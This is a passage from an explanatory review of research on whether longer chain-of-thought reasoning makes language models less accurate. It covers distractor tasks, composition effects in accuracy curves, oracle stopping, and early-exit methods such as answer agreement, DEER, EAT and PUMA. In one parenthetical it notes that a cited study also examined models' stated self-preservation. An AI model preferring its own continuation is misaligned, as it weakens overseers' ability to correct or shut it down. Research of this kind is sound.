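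If the settled opinion were the better one, these models should simply have moved to it at once. The accuracy figures for Llama suggest otherwise:

| Benchmark | One ordinary answer | Repeated answers | Repeated answers after five ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

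Without the ordinary answers in the prompt, the model did much worse when it answered repeatedly than when it answered once. The unusual instructions may partly explain this, since they included a sample string of letters to show the format. The models also wrote no reasoning between answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about longer chains of thought.

Kim and colleagues also trained the models to match their earlier probabilities to their later ones, which turns the advice to move now into a training method. This greatly reduced the drift. With five ordinary answers in the prompt, the trained Llama scored 77.0% on CommonsenseQA, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for one ordinary answer from the untrained model. But the results varied between benchmarks, and reducing drift did not always improve calibration.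 As with training fast answers on slow ones, the model also learns any mistakes in its later probabilities.

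## Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

If longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some kind of question, it is a mistake to defer to the longer computation on those questions. Stopping a model early can make its answers more accurate only if further reasoning sometimes turns correct answers into wrong ones. Researchers have reported both effects. Hu and colleagues describe the usual finding as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. The evidence for the fall is hard to interpret because many studies compare long chains with short ones that also differ in other ways.

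### Simple questions with distracting details

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. A typical question in the simplest task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant passages, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The passages contain probabilities and other numbers in one version and snippets of Python code in another.

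The researchers compared reasoning lengths in two ways. For the controlled comparison, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning on the same questions. They gave Claude and the open models a token budget and a phrase such as "think harder", and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort. For the natural comparison, they did not specify a length, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

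With the numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both comparisons, from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. With the Python distractors, its accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% as the requested budget grew. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same on the numerical version when the researchers set its effort level, and improved with more effort on the Python version.

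DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop. With five numerical distractors, its shortest natural responses were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%. But this drop didn't appear in the controlled comparison.

The models often got distracted in their reasoning, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. Some questions resembled famous puzzles. One described a room in which there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, and the task was to say how many rooms there were. The models recognised the Birthday Paradox and started solving that instead. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, especially for o3, apparently because the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

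In another task, models predicted students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Several other models showed no clear trend. Opus 4 largely avoided the problem when its prompt included the details and grades of eight or sixteen other students.

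The last ability task used 200 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which job, pet and so on. In the natural comparison, Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse in their longer responses, where they tended to test one hypothesis after another and second-guess sound deductions. The controlled results were less consistent. Opus 4 improved with moderate reasoning, then got worse, then recovered.

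Gema and colleagues found no decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. One of the four, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant information to its problems, so a distractor alone isn't enough to produce the effect. Their own tasks prove that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but since they designed the tasks to find such failures, the results can't show how common they are. (They also studied stated self-preservation, which is a matter of behaviour more than ability.)

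### Whether confusion causes both length and error

A reader discussing *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that confusion might make a model both reason for longer and answer wrongly. Long responses would then be less accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

This could easily produce a large drop in accuracy between the shortest and longest of several attempts at a question. Suppose a model gets confused on one attempt in five. Its confused attempts are long and right 30% of the time, while its other attempts are short and right 95% of the time. Among five attempts at a question, the shortest is almost never a confused one, so it is right about 95% of the time. The longest is a confused one whenever at least one attempt is confused, which has a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% chance of happening. It is therefore right only 0.67 × 30% + 0.33 × 95% = 51% of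 the time. Even so, stopping the confused attempts sooner might not have made any of them right.

Some other studies don't compare responses to the same question. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains shorter than 256 tokens were right more than 80% of the time and chains longer than 1,024 tokens less than 30%, and suggests that long chains often reflect confusion. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, found signs of this confusion in the text. Among chains of similar length from a small Nvidia model, wrong ones recalculated the same numbers and contradicted themselves more often than right ones.

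Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the objection more directly. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired a shorter chain with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Before pairing, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 for Qwen3-4B. After pairing, the relationship nearly disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chain in each pair was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, were 1.9 points more accurate with the longer chain.

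This is good evidence that wordiness does little harm. But Wang and Reid required both chains to follow the same plan, which excluded the cases that matter most for deciding when to stop, those in which a model abandons a good plan for a bad one.

The objection is much weaker against Gema and colleagues' controlled comparison. They set the budgets themselves and averaged over all the responses at each one, so a model's confusion on a particular attempt couldn't determine which group that attempt belonged to. If accuracy falls as the requested budget rises, the request must have caused the fall, though not necessarily through the extra length. Telling a model to think harder about counting two pieces of fruit, for example, could suggest that the question is a trick. But someone choosing a setting mainly needs to know the effect of the request.

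### Assigned budgets on other tasks

Gema and colleagues tested only models from before 2026, so their percentages may not hold for current ones. Tests that compare assigned budgets on newer models mostly show gains that level off. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past events and has models forecast them, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its effort level rose to high, but did no better at xhigh. It also used many more tools at high effort than at lower levels, so it probably had more evidence as well as more time to think. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh, which could reflect either a plateau or a slight decline.

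Larger losses still occur with small models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, with budgets from 10 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions to GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, with 96.0% accuracy at the smallest budget and 85.5% at the largest. Most of its errors at the large budget involved solutions that were partly right but had a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps in these solutions and accepted the conclusion. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, a larger budget raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

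The judge's failure resembles the failures on the fruit questions. In both cases, the prompt contains material that looks relevant but leads to the wrong answer, and a longer budget gives the model more opportunity to use it.

Long reasoning can also fail to correct an early mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHA-style visual puzzles. The open models that reasoned most formed wrong beliefs within the first few steps, and more than four-fifths of their reasoning built on them. The models often invented evidence for these beliefs instead of checking the screenshot, especially when they reasoned for longer. A short run would probably have been wrong too, so the extra reasoning was mostly wasted rather than harmful. The exceptions are chains that worked out the correct solution and then returned to the original belief.

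### Correct answers that models abandon

Harmful overthinking means reaching a correct answer and then losing it through further reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two open 32-billion-parameter models. They cut reasoning chains short or extended them by adding "Wait", so that every problem had an answer at every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

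On 60 AIME problems, accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens. By 16,000 it had fallen from 55.8% to 54.9% for the DeepSeek model and from 47.6% to 45.8% for s1-32B, the model from the original budget-forcing experiments. On GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

The researchers also read 80 examples in which a correct answer became wrong at a larger budget. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, the DeepSeek model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. It then wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and by 8,000 tokens its answer was 198. In another 16 examples, the model tried a different method and made a mistake carrying it out.

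These examples are more convincing than some of the statistics. The paper describes a single deterministic run per problem. With 60 problems, the score could then change only in steps of 1.7 points, so a drop of 0.9 points can't come from such runs. The counts of answer changes don't fit their definition either. Each count should cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should get smaller as the starting budget rises. Yet the number of changes from right to wrong rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000.

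Forcing models to continue may also have caused some of the losses. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that accuracy on the easiest MATH-500 problems peaked at around 1,000 tokens. When Zhengdong He and colleagues let models stop on their own, even unusually long attempts at easy questions were only slightly less accurate. To rule out an effect of forcing, Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined 312 long chains produced without it and found that the longest were the least accurate. But this also compares chains by their natural length, so confusion could explain both the length and the errors.

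Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, reported much larger losses. They split each chain at its line breaks and forced the model to answer before any reasoning and after every step. They then calculated how accurate the model would be if an oracle with access to the answer key stopped each chain at its first correct answer.

This perfect stopping raised accuracy on image questions by nearly 10 points on average, with a maximum gain of 21% according to the abstract. The gains on text questions were at least as large. Perfect stopping raised Qwen3's score from 55.8% with full chains to 77.9% on GPQA, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 2025 AIME problems.

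They also analysed 4,842 chains on image questions in which the model had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Arithmetic mistakes were never the main cause for any combination of model and benchmark. More often, the model misread the image on a second look or drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, one model correctly counted six missing bricks, then decided that only two were missing on the right and changed its total to five.

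### How accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

Zhou, Rong and Lin, who defined the stop-now and finish probabilities, think studies like these overstate the harm. One of their reasons is that some curves show the average accuracy of only the chains still running at each budget. Chains that finish early, usually on easy problems, drop out of that average.

Their example has four chains. I give the budgets here only to make it concrete.

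| Chain | Forced answer at 2,000 tokens | Forced answer at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Already finished |
| B | Right | Already finished |
| C | Right | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy of running chains | 75% | 50% |

Accuracy falls by 25 points even though no chain's answer has changed. The fall is entirely a composition effect, meaning that average accuracy changes because the set of chains still running changes.

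To separate the two causes in general, let *R* be the chains running at the smaller budget and *R*′ the ones that are still running at the larger budget. The curve shows the later accuracy of *R*′ minus the earlier accuracy of *R*. Subtracting and adding the earlier accuracy of *R*′ gives

change in curve = (later accuracy of *R*′ − earlier accuracy of *R*′) + (earlier accuracy of *R*′ − earlier accuracy of *R*).

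The first bracket compares the same chains at both budgets, so it measures how their answers changed. The second compares two groups of chains at the same budget, so it measures the composition effect. In the example, *R*′ contains chains C and D, which were 50% accurate at both budgets, so the first bracket is 50 − 50 = 0. The second is 50 − 75 = −25.

Zhou, Rong and Lin applied this to six small reasoning models. The table shows some of their results in percentage points, with the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens added up.

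| Model and benchmark | Change in curve | Answer change | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B, MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |

Wherever the curve fell, the chains still running had improved. When the researchers let the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue to 16,384 tokens, the curve fell by 28.6 points from 4,096 tokens onwards. The composition effect was −36.5 points and the answer change was +7.9. The margin of error for the answer change runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so the answers may have become slightly worse at those lengths.

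The composition effect probably also explains a curve in Caldarella and colleagues' paper. The curve plots the chance that a chain still has the right answer a given number of steps after first reaching it, and it falls to about 20% after 100 steps. Yet in the paper's averages for image questions, 66.5% of chains ended with the right answer and only 10.1% had reached it and then lost it, so 87% (66.5/76.6) of the chains that ever reached the right answer ended with it. The average chain had only 17 steps, so the 20% can describe only a few exceptionally long chains.

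But the composition effect can't explain every decline. Gema and colleagues used the same questions at every budget in their controlled comparison, as did Zhou, Ling and colleagues for their AIME curve. No chains dropped out, so some answers did get worse.

### Continuing from a correct answer

Average accuracy can also improve while some chains go from right to wrong, if more go from wrong to right. To measure these losses separately, Zhou, Rong and Lin found 379 points in reasoning chains at which the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would have answered a MATH-500 problem correctly. They chose the points without looking at how the chains ended, and sampled four new continuations from each point.

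Continuing the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points in the reasoning, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At 13 points, at least two of the four lost it.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a separate run of eight fresh chains on each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the chains that reached a correct answer early and then lost it. It seems that the model rarely abandons a correct answer at random, and that a few problems have a particular wrong answer that it repeatedly switches to.

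The 3.6-point loss was measured only on answers that were already right, where continuing could not raise accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model should have stopped. A user without the answer key can't tell which answers are right and has to stop or continue on all of them. If 60% of current answers are right and continuing spoils 3.6% of them, the spoiled answers lower accuracy by 2.2 points. Continuing raises accuracy overall if it corrects more than 5.4% of the wrong answers.

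A correct answer can also disappear temporarily, so stopping when the answer gets worse can lock in an error that the model would have corrected. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to notice a mistake and suggested a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

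### What perfect stopping could gain

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tested an oracle, which chose the best of the answers they had forced every 512 tokens. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 110 and 80 chains, each gain comes from two chains. The margins of error run from zero to 4.5 points for the smaller model and from zero to 6.2 points for the larger, so somewhat larger gains are possible, but not gains as large as Caldarella and colleagues' 22 or 33 points.

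The type of task explains part of the difference. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test six open models on four kinds of question. They cut each reasoning chain roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut. They then subtracted each chain's final accuracy from its highest accuracy at any cut.

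| Benchmark | Average loss after the best point |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 17.0 points |

The loss on MATH-500 is close to the loss Zhou, Rong and Lin found, while the losses on programming and science are several times larger. Their conclusion that early stopping brings little benefit may therefore hold only for mathematics.

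But some of the losses in the table are illusory, because the method picks the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a chain has a true 50% chance of giving the right answer at each of twenty cuts. With 16 sampled answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will average 73%, so the chain will appear to lose 23 points even though nothing has changed. This error is small when the chance is close to 100% throughout, as on many MATH-500 problems. The contrast between benchmarks is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

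Guan and colleagues checked how much the number of sampled answers affected the loss. The average loss over all four benchmarks was 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.9 with 8, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. These figures closely fit the formula 7 + 8.2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. If the pattern continued, the loss would level off at about 7 points, so noise from the limited number of samples would explain only a small part of the loss.

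An oracle can also benefit from luck that more sampling doesn't remove. A model working on a multiple-choice question may consider each option in turn and lean towards whichever it is discussing. The oracle stops the model at the right option, before the model has found a good reason to prefer it.

Caldarella and colleagues' oracle gives a chain many more chances to be right by luck, because it forces one answer after every step and counts a single correct answer as success. If each answer from an unfinished chain had only a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct answer in 50 steps would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Neighbouring answers are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but Qwen3's AIME chains averaged 372 steps. Guan and colleagues averaged 16 answers at each cut, so one lucky answer counted for only a sixteenth as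 much, and they found a loss of 4.9 points on AIME. The models differ, but the way of counting probably explains much of the gap between 4.9 and 33 points.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that early correct answers are not lucky guesses, because lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions. They found that harmful overthinking affected 24% of the free-form questions that models could solve and only 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that models simply guess among the options. But the free-form questions may have been harder, and a model can also go through several candidate answers to a free-form question before checking any of them.

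An oracle gains more accuracy when it can choose more finely. Guan and colleagues compared three oracles, all with access to the answer key. Full reasoning was right 72.3% of the time. Choosing between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question raised this to about 73%, choosing a token cap for each question raised it to 76%, and choosing a stopping point for each chain raised it to 81%. More than half of the possible gain therefore depends on telling apart different chains on the same question, where luck has the most influence. Caldarella and colleagues' practical rule, which stopped when the answer had stayed the same for several steps, lowered accuracy.

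The oracle that stopped each chain separately could match full reasoning with about 14% of the tokens, while the one that set a cap for each question needed 35%.

### Differences between models

The same model can abandon correct answers rarely or often, depending on how its operator runs it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. It uses the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as Zhou, Rong and Lin.

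Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 read the model's failed chains and look for correct solutions that the model hadn't kept. At full precision, the model reached and then lost the correct answer on 19 of 500 MATH-500 problems, or 3.8%. Zhou, Rong and Lin found a rate of 3.4% using eight fresh chains per problem. The agreement is reassuring because Lotfi and colleagues didn't force any answers.

After one severe form of compression, to 3 bits per parameter, the number rose from 19 to 139. The average chain grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. Some of these chains never produced a final answer, so not all of them ended in a wrong one. Milder compression did much less damage.

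Lotfi and colleagues then made the models less likely to write words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Across five models, this shortened chains by 12–23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. For the severely compressed model, it reduced the number of lost answers by up to 58%. Because they changed the reasoning itself instead of sorting finished chains, this is some of the best evidence that needless reconsideration can cause errors.

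Models also use reconsideration to fix errors, so removing all of it would be a mistake. Lee and colleagues tried to separate useful reconsideration from harmful reconsideration in training, by rewarding the parts of a chain that led to a correct answer and penalizing the parts that led away from one. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 59.5%, compared with 58.1% for the best training method without this change, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems was 2.8 points lower. Correct chains from the new method contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as correct chains from standard training.

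### Which claims survive

Longer reasoning can make answers worse, even in experiments that assigned different budgets to the same questions. The clearest losses, roughly 10 to 20 points, occurred on simple tasks with misleading material in the prompt. For example, if a historian asks when a letter was written and pastes in ten pages of unrelated correspondence, the answer from a short run may be more reliable.

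The broader claim, that accuracy generally falls once reasoning passes a certain length, has much weaker support. Comparisons of long and short chains can't establish it, because confusion and the composition effect would produce the same pattern. Experiments that forced models to continue reasoning found declines of only one to three points, which may not apply to a model that stops on its own.

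Models sometimes abandon correct answers. Small, uncompressed models do this in about 3–4% of chains on competition mathematics. The rate seems higher in science and programming, and it may be different for the largest current models.

The 20- or 30-point gains from perfect stopping are larger than a real system could achieve. The realistic upper limit is about two points on MATH-500 and perhaps several times that on harder science questions. To get even part of this gain, a system has to recognise a good answer without the answer key.

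## Does a settled answer mean that the reasoning is finished?

A user without an answer key can still see whether a model's answer has stopped changing. Many early-exit methods, which end a chain of thought before the model would, rely on this. If a model gives the same answer at several points in a row, it seems likely that the problem is solved and the rest of the chain is wasted.

### Reading the current answer

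These methods read the current answer by forcing one from a copy of the chain while the original continues.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned about this for 1,060 tokens, and its forced answers were:

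| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer was available after 512 tokens, so a perfect stopping rule would save half the chain. A rule that stops after two matching answers would stop at 128 tokens and return 99, which is Allen's age today. Requiring three matching answers would return the right answer, 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. After subtracting the four or five tokens that each forced answer takes, this rule would save about 8 tokens out of 1,065.

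Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, made an influential case for stopping a model's reasoning once its answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and looked for the point after which the answer never changed. On mathematics tasks, they report, models typically reached this point after about 60% of the steps. The point varied by task. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it most often came near the start of the reasoning on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 90% on GPQA Diamond and the AIME. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, similarly found that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

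These figures show how much could be saved by stopping once an answer will not change again, but that point can be identified only after the chain has ended. When Liu and Wang stopped the chain after a fixed number of identical answers in a row, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 55%, and the other four models lost between 23 and 39 points. On NaturalQuestions, all five models became slightly more accurate and used 21–45% fewer tokens. Stopping on repeated answers seems to work well enough on questions that need little reasoning, although a lower effort level would probably give much of the same benefit there.

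### A search for a safe agreement rule

The large losses might only mean that the rule stopped too readily. To check this, Mo, Zhao and Geng tested 3,520 versions of the rule in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They generated one chain for each problem, froze it, and forced answers from copies, so that every version was tested on the same reasoning. A version could stop when 60%, 80% or all of the latest 1 to 30 forced answers matched. The versions also differed in how often they forced an answer, how early they could stop, and whether they ignored malformed answers or ones containing words such as "wait".

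The researchers set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of tokens, while the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. None of the 3,520 rules met any standard. Only 40 kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens. Rules that saved at least 10% of tokens lost at least 2.7 points of accuracy, and those that saved at least 30% lost at least 11.8.

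Mo, Zhao and Geng call the search preregistered, though they recorded their plan in their own repository rather than an outside registry. A bigger concern is that the result depends on some very small samples. For each seed, they judged the rules on problems that included 100 from MATH-500 but only 8 and 6 from two harder competitions, and they gave each benchmark equal weight. When they weighted every problem equally, 634 rules stayed within the one-point limit and the best saved 9.1%, just short of the standard.

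The result also varied between sets of problems. On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest standard. None of them met it on the problems used for judging, but 364 met it on a final test set. A rule that looks safe on one set of problems may therefore be unsafe on another, but these results don't show that agreement can never work.

### Why a wrong answer can stay the same

Forced answers often agree far too early to be reliable. In 1,500 MATH-500 chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers found the first point at which three forced answers in a row matched without any hedging words. The matching answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. When they counted matches regardless of hedging words, across both models and all three competitions, half the chains reached their first agreement within the first tenth of their length.

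Mo, Zhao and Geng explain this by noting that forcing an answer makes the model write something whether or not it has worked anything out. One problem asks for a cosine, which equals −24/25. The model's forced answer was 0 at 27 checkpoints in a row, covering nearly half the chain, before it reached the right value. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two-thirds of the chain, the forced answer was the letter D, although the question had no lettered options.

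Their experiment with two wordings of the request supports this explanation. The two wordings drew different answers 54% of the time early in a chain and 16% near the end. If the model had settled on a mistaken answer early on, both wordings should have produced it. Two people also classified 134 cases, all from a single run, in which the forced answers had agreed on something wrong. The model had settled on a wrong value in only a quarter of these cases. In 57% it had not yet settled on any answer, and the rest were formatting errors like the letter D.

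Successive forced answers also share most of their text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent chains.

Requiring more matching answers reduces the problem, but it also uses up the savings:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the chain later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 5 | 21% | 60% |
| 12 | 11% | 32% |
| 24 | 7% | 13% |
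| 30 | 7% | 8% |

When the rule required twelve matching answers, it stopped 2,045 chains, including 216 whose answers would later have changed. Of these 216, stopping prevented a correction in 155, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and kept a correct answer that would have been lost in 16. Stopping therefore lowered accuracy on the 2,045 chains by (155 − 16)/2,045, or about 7 percentage points.

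The imbalance between 155 and 16 is partly expected. Chains like these end correctly about 93% of the time, so stopping them early can lose far more correct answers than it can save. But the same is true of most chains an operator would want to shorten, at least on problems the model is good at.

### The same chain, asked in two ways

How a model is asked for its answer can matter even after it has done most of its reasoning. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a simple bidding problem. The model is told an item's value to the bidder, five or seven possible bids, and the chance of winning with each. It must choose the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the difference between the item's value and the bid, multiplied by the chance of winning. For example, if an item is worth $100, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning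 has an expected profit of $20, while an $80 bid with an 80% chance has an expected profit of $16.

The researchers had each model reason for 768 tokens and then asked for the letter of its chosen bid in two ways. They either added the request while the reasoning block was still open or first added the marker that closes the block. They scored each model by the share of the gap it closed between its bids without reasoning and a calculator's bids.

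With eBay prices, Phi-4-mini-reasoning made up 42% of the gap when the reasoning block was open and 84% when it was closed. On a simulated advertising market, its score rose from 24% to 81%. The reasoning chains were the same, so the extra profit came entirely from how the answer was requested. The model's answer letter matched the choice stated in its reasoning 57% of the time with the block open and 95% with it closed. Closing the block made no detectable difference for Qwen3-4B, and the other four models gained 5 to 14 points on the eBay task.

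An experimenter who left the block open might conclude that Phi-4-mini-reasoning needs much more than 768 tokens for this task, when most of the problem was how the answer was requested. Closing the block is clearly the better default, but the chain can still be unfinished. In one chain, Qwen3-4B had worked out that bid A was the best so far and was still calculating the profit from bid E when the budget ran out. Its forced answer was C, the highest bid. When the researchers let it continue, it finished the list and chose A.

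Khaleti and colleagues also tried comparing the answer with the reasoning. A program extracted the expected profits the model had written down and flagged any bid that didn't match the largest. Replacing the 20% of bids it flagged most strongly with the calculator's choices closed 89% of the gap on average, compared with 74% for replacing a random 20%. Unlike agreement between successive answers, a check like this could have caught the 99 in the problem about Allen's age, if the chain had already labelled 99 as his present age. But the check works only when the reasoning contains something a program can compare with the answer, and for many questions it doesn't.

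### Confidence, entropy and repetition

Other early-exit methods look for different signs that a chain is finished. The best known is DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, developed. It waits for points where the model seems about to change direction, such as when it writes "Wait", then forces a trial answer and stops if the model is confident enough in it. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the *n* tokens of the answer:

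*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95 has a confidence of about 0.946. Typical thresholds are 0.95 or higher, so a system using one would let the model keep reasoning. A placeholder answer can appear many times in a row without reaching such a threshold, which may be why confidence is a better signal than repetition.

DEER's developers report that, across 11 models, it shortened chains by 19–80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5 points. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested DEER the same way as their agreement rules, and it met all three standards. At the setting they chose for the strictest standard, it used 28.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. The results also held on two models they hadn't used to choose the settings.

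DEER differs from the agreement rules in both what it measures and where, so another comparison varied the two separately. Within the one-point limit, agreement saved 0.2% of tokens at regular intervals and 3.9% at DEER's stopping points, while confidence saved 13.9% and 28.3%. Switching from agreement to confidence therefore increased the savings more than switching to DEER's stopping points did.

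Confidence can also mislead. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, applied a confidence rule to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on hard mathematics problems. Its answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 55% for full reasoning. Their own method combines confidence with agreement. For each candidate answer *a* in the last few steps, it calculates

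score of *a* = *α* × (share of steps that gave *a*) + (1 − *α*) × (average confidence in *a*),

and stops when the highest score passes a threshold. This saved 25–30% of tokens on average while staying within one or two points of full accuracy. Agreement may therefore still be useful alongside another signal, even if it is unsafe alone.

It is also possible to measure uncertainty without forcing a whole answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, close the reasoning in a copy of the chain and look only at the probabilities for the next token. They calculate its entropy,

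*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. Their rule stops when the entropy has stopped fluctuating, whether or not it is low. It can therefore also give up on a question when the model remains unsure but further reasoning no longer changes how unsure it is. They report 13–21% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME problems with no loss of accuracy. A second, smaller model can calculate the entropy from the text alone, so the method can work with commercial models that show their reasoning but not their probabilities.

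PUMA, a method proposed by Min and colleagues, starts from the reasoning, while the signals discussed so far come from the answer. Min and colleagues trained a small model to compare each step with the one before it and flag steps that only repeat earlier work. PUMA forces an answer only at flagged steps. It normally stops when two in a row give the same answer, the first with more than 98% confidence and the second with confidence not much lower.

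Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens with no loss of average accuracy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, average accuracy was 82.5% with PUMA, 81.7% with full reasoning and 23.2% with Liu and Wang's agreement rule. The averages slightly overstate PUMA's accuracy because each year's thirty AIME problems count as much as the 500 in MATH-500. With PUMA, Qwen3 did better on the 2024 AIME problems but lost 2.7 points on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems.

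### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from the developers of each method. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten methods on five models, several of them newer than the ones the methods were designed for. Like Mo, Zhao and Geng, they recorded each chain once and replayed it for every method. These are average accuracies on mathematics and science:

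| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | PUMA | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 70.5% |

DEER and PUMA lost accuracy on every model, and their lead over agreement was much smaller than in the earlier tests. However, DEER scored higher than agreement on all five models on a measure combining accuracy and token use. Nguyen and colleagues used the methods' default settings, so choosing new thresholds for each model might recover some of the lost accuracy. But a method that needs new thresholds for every model is less useful than its original results suggest.

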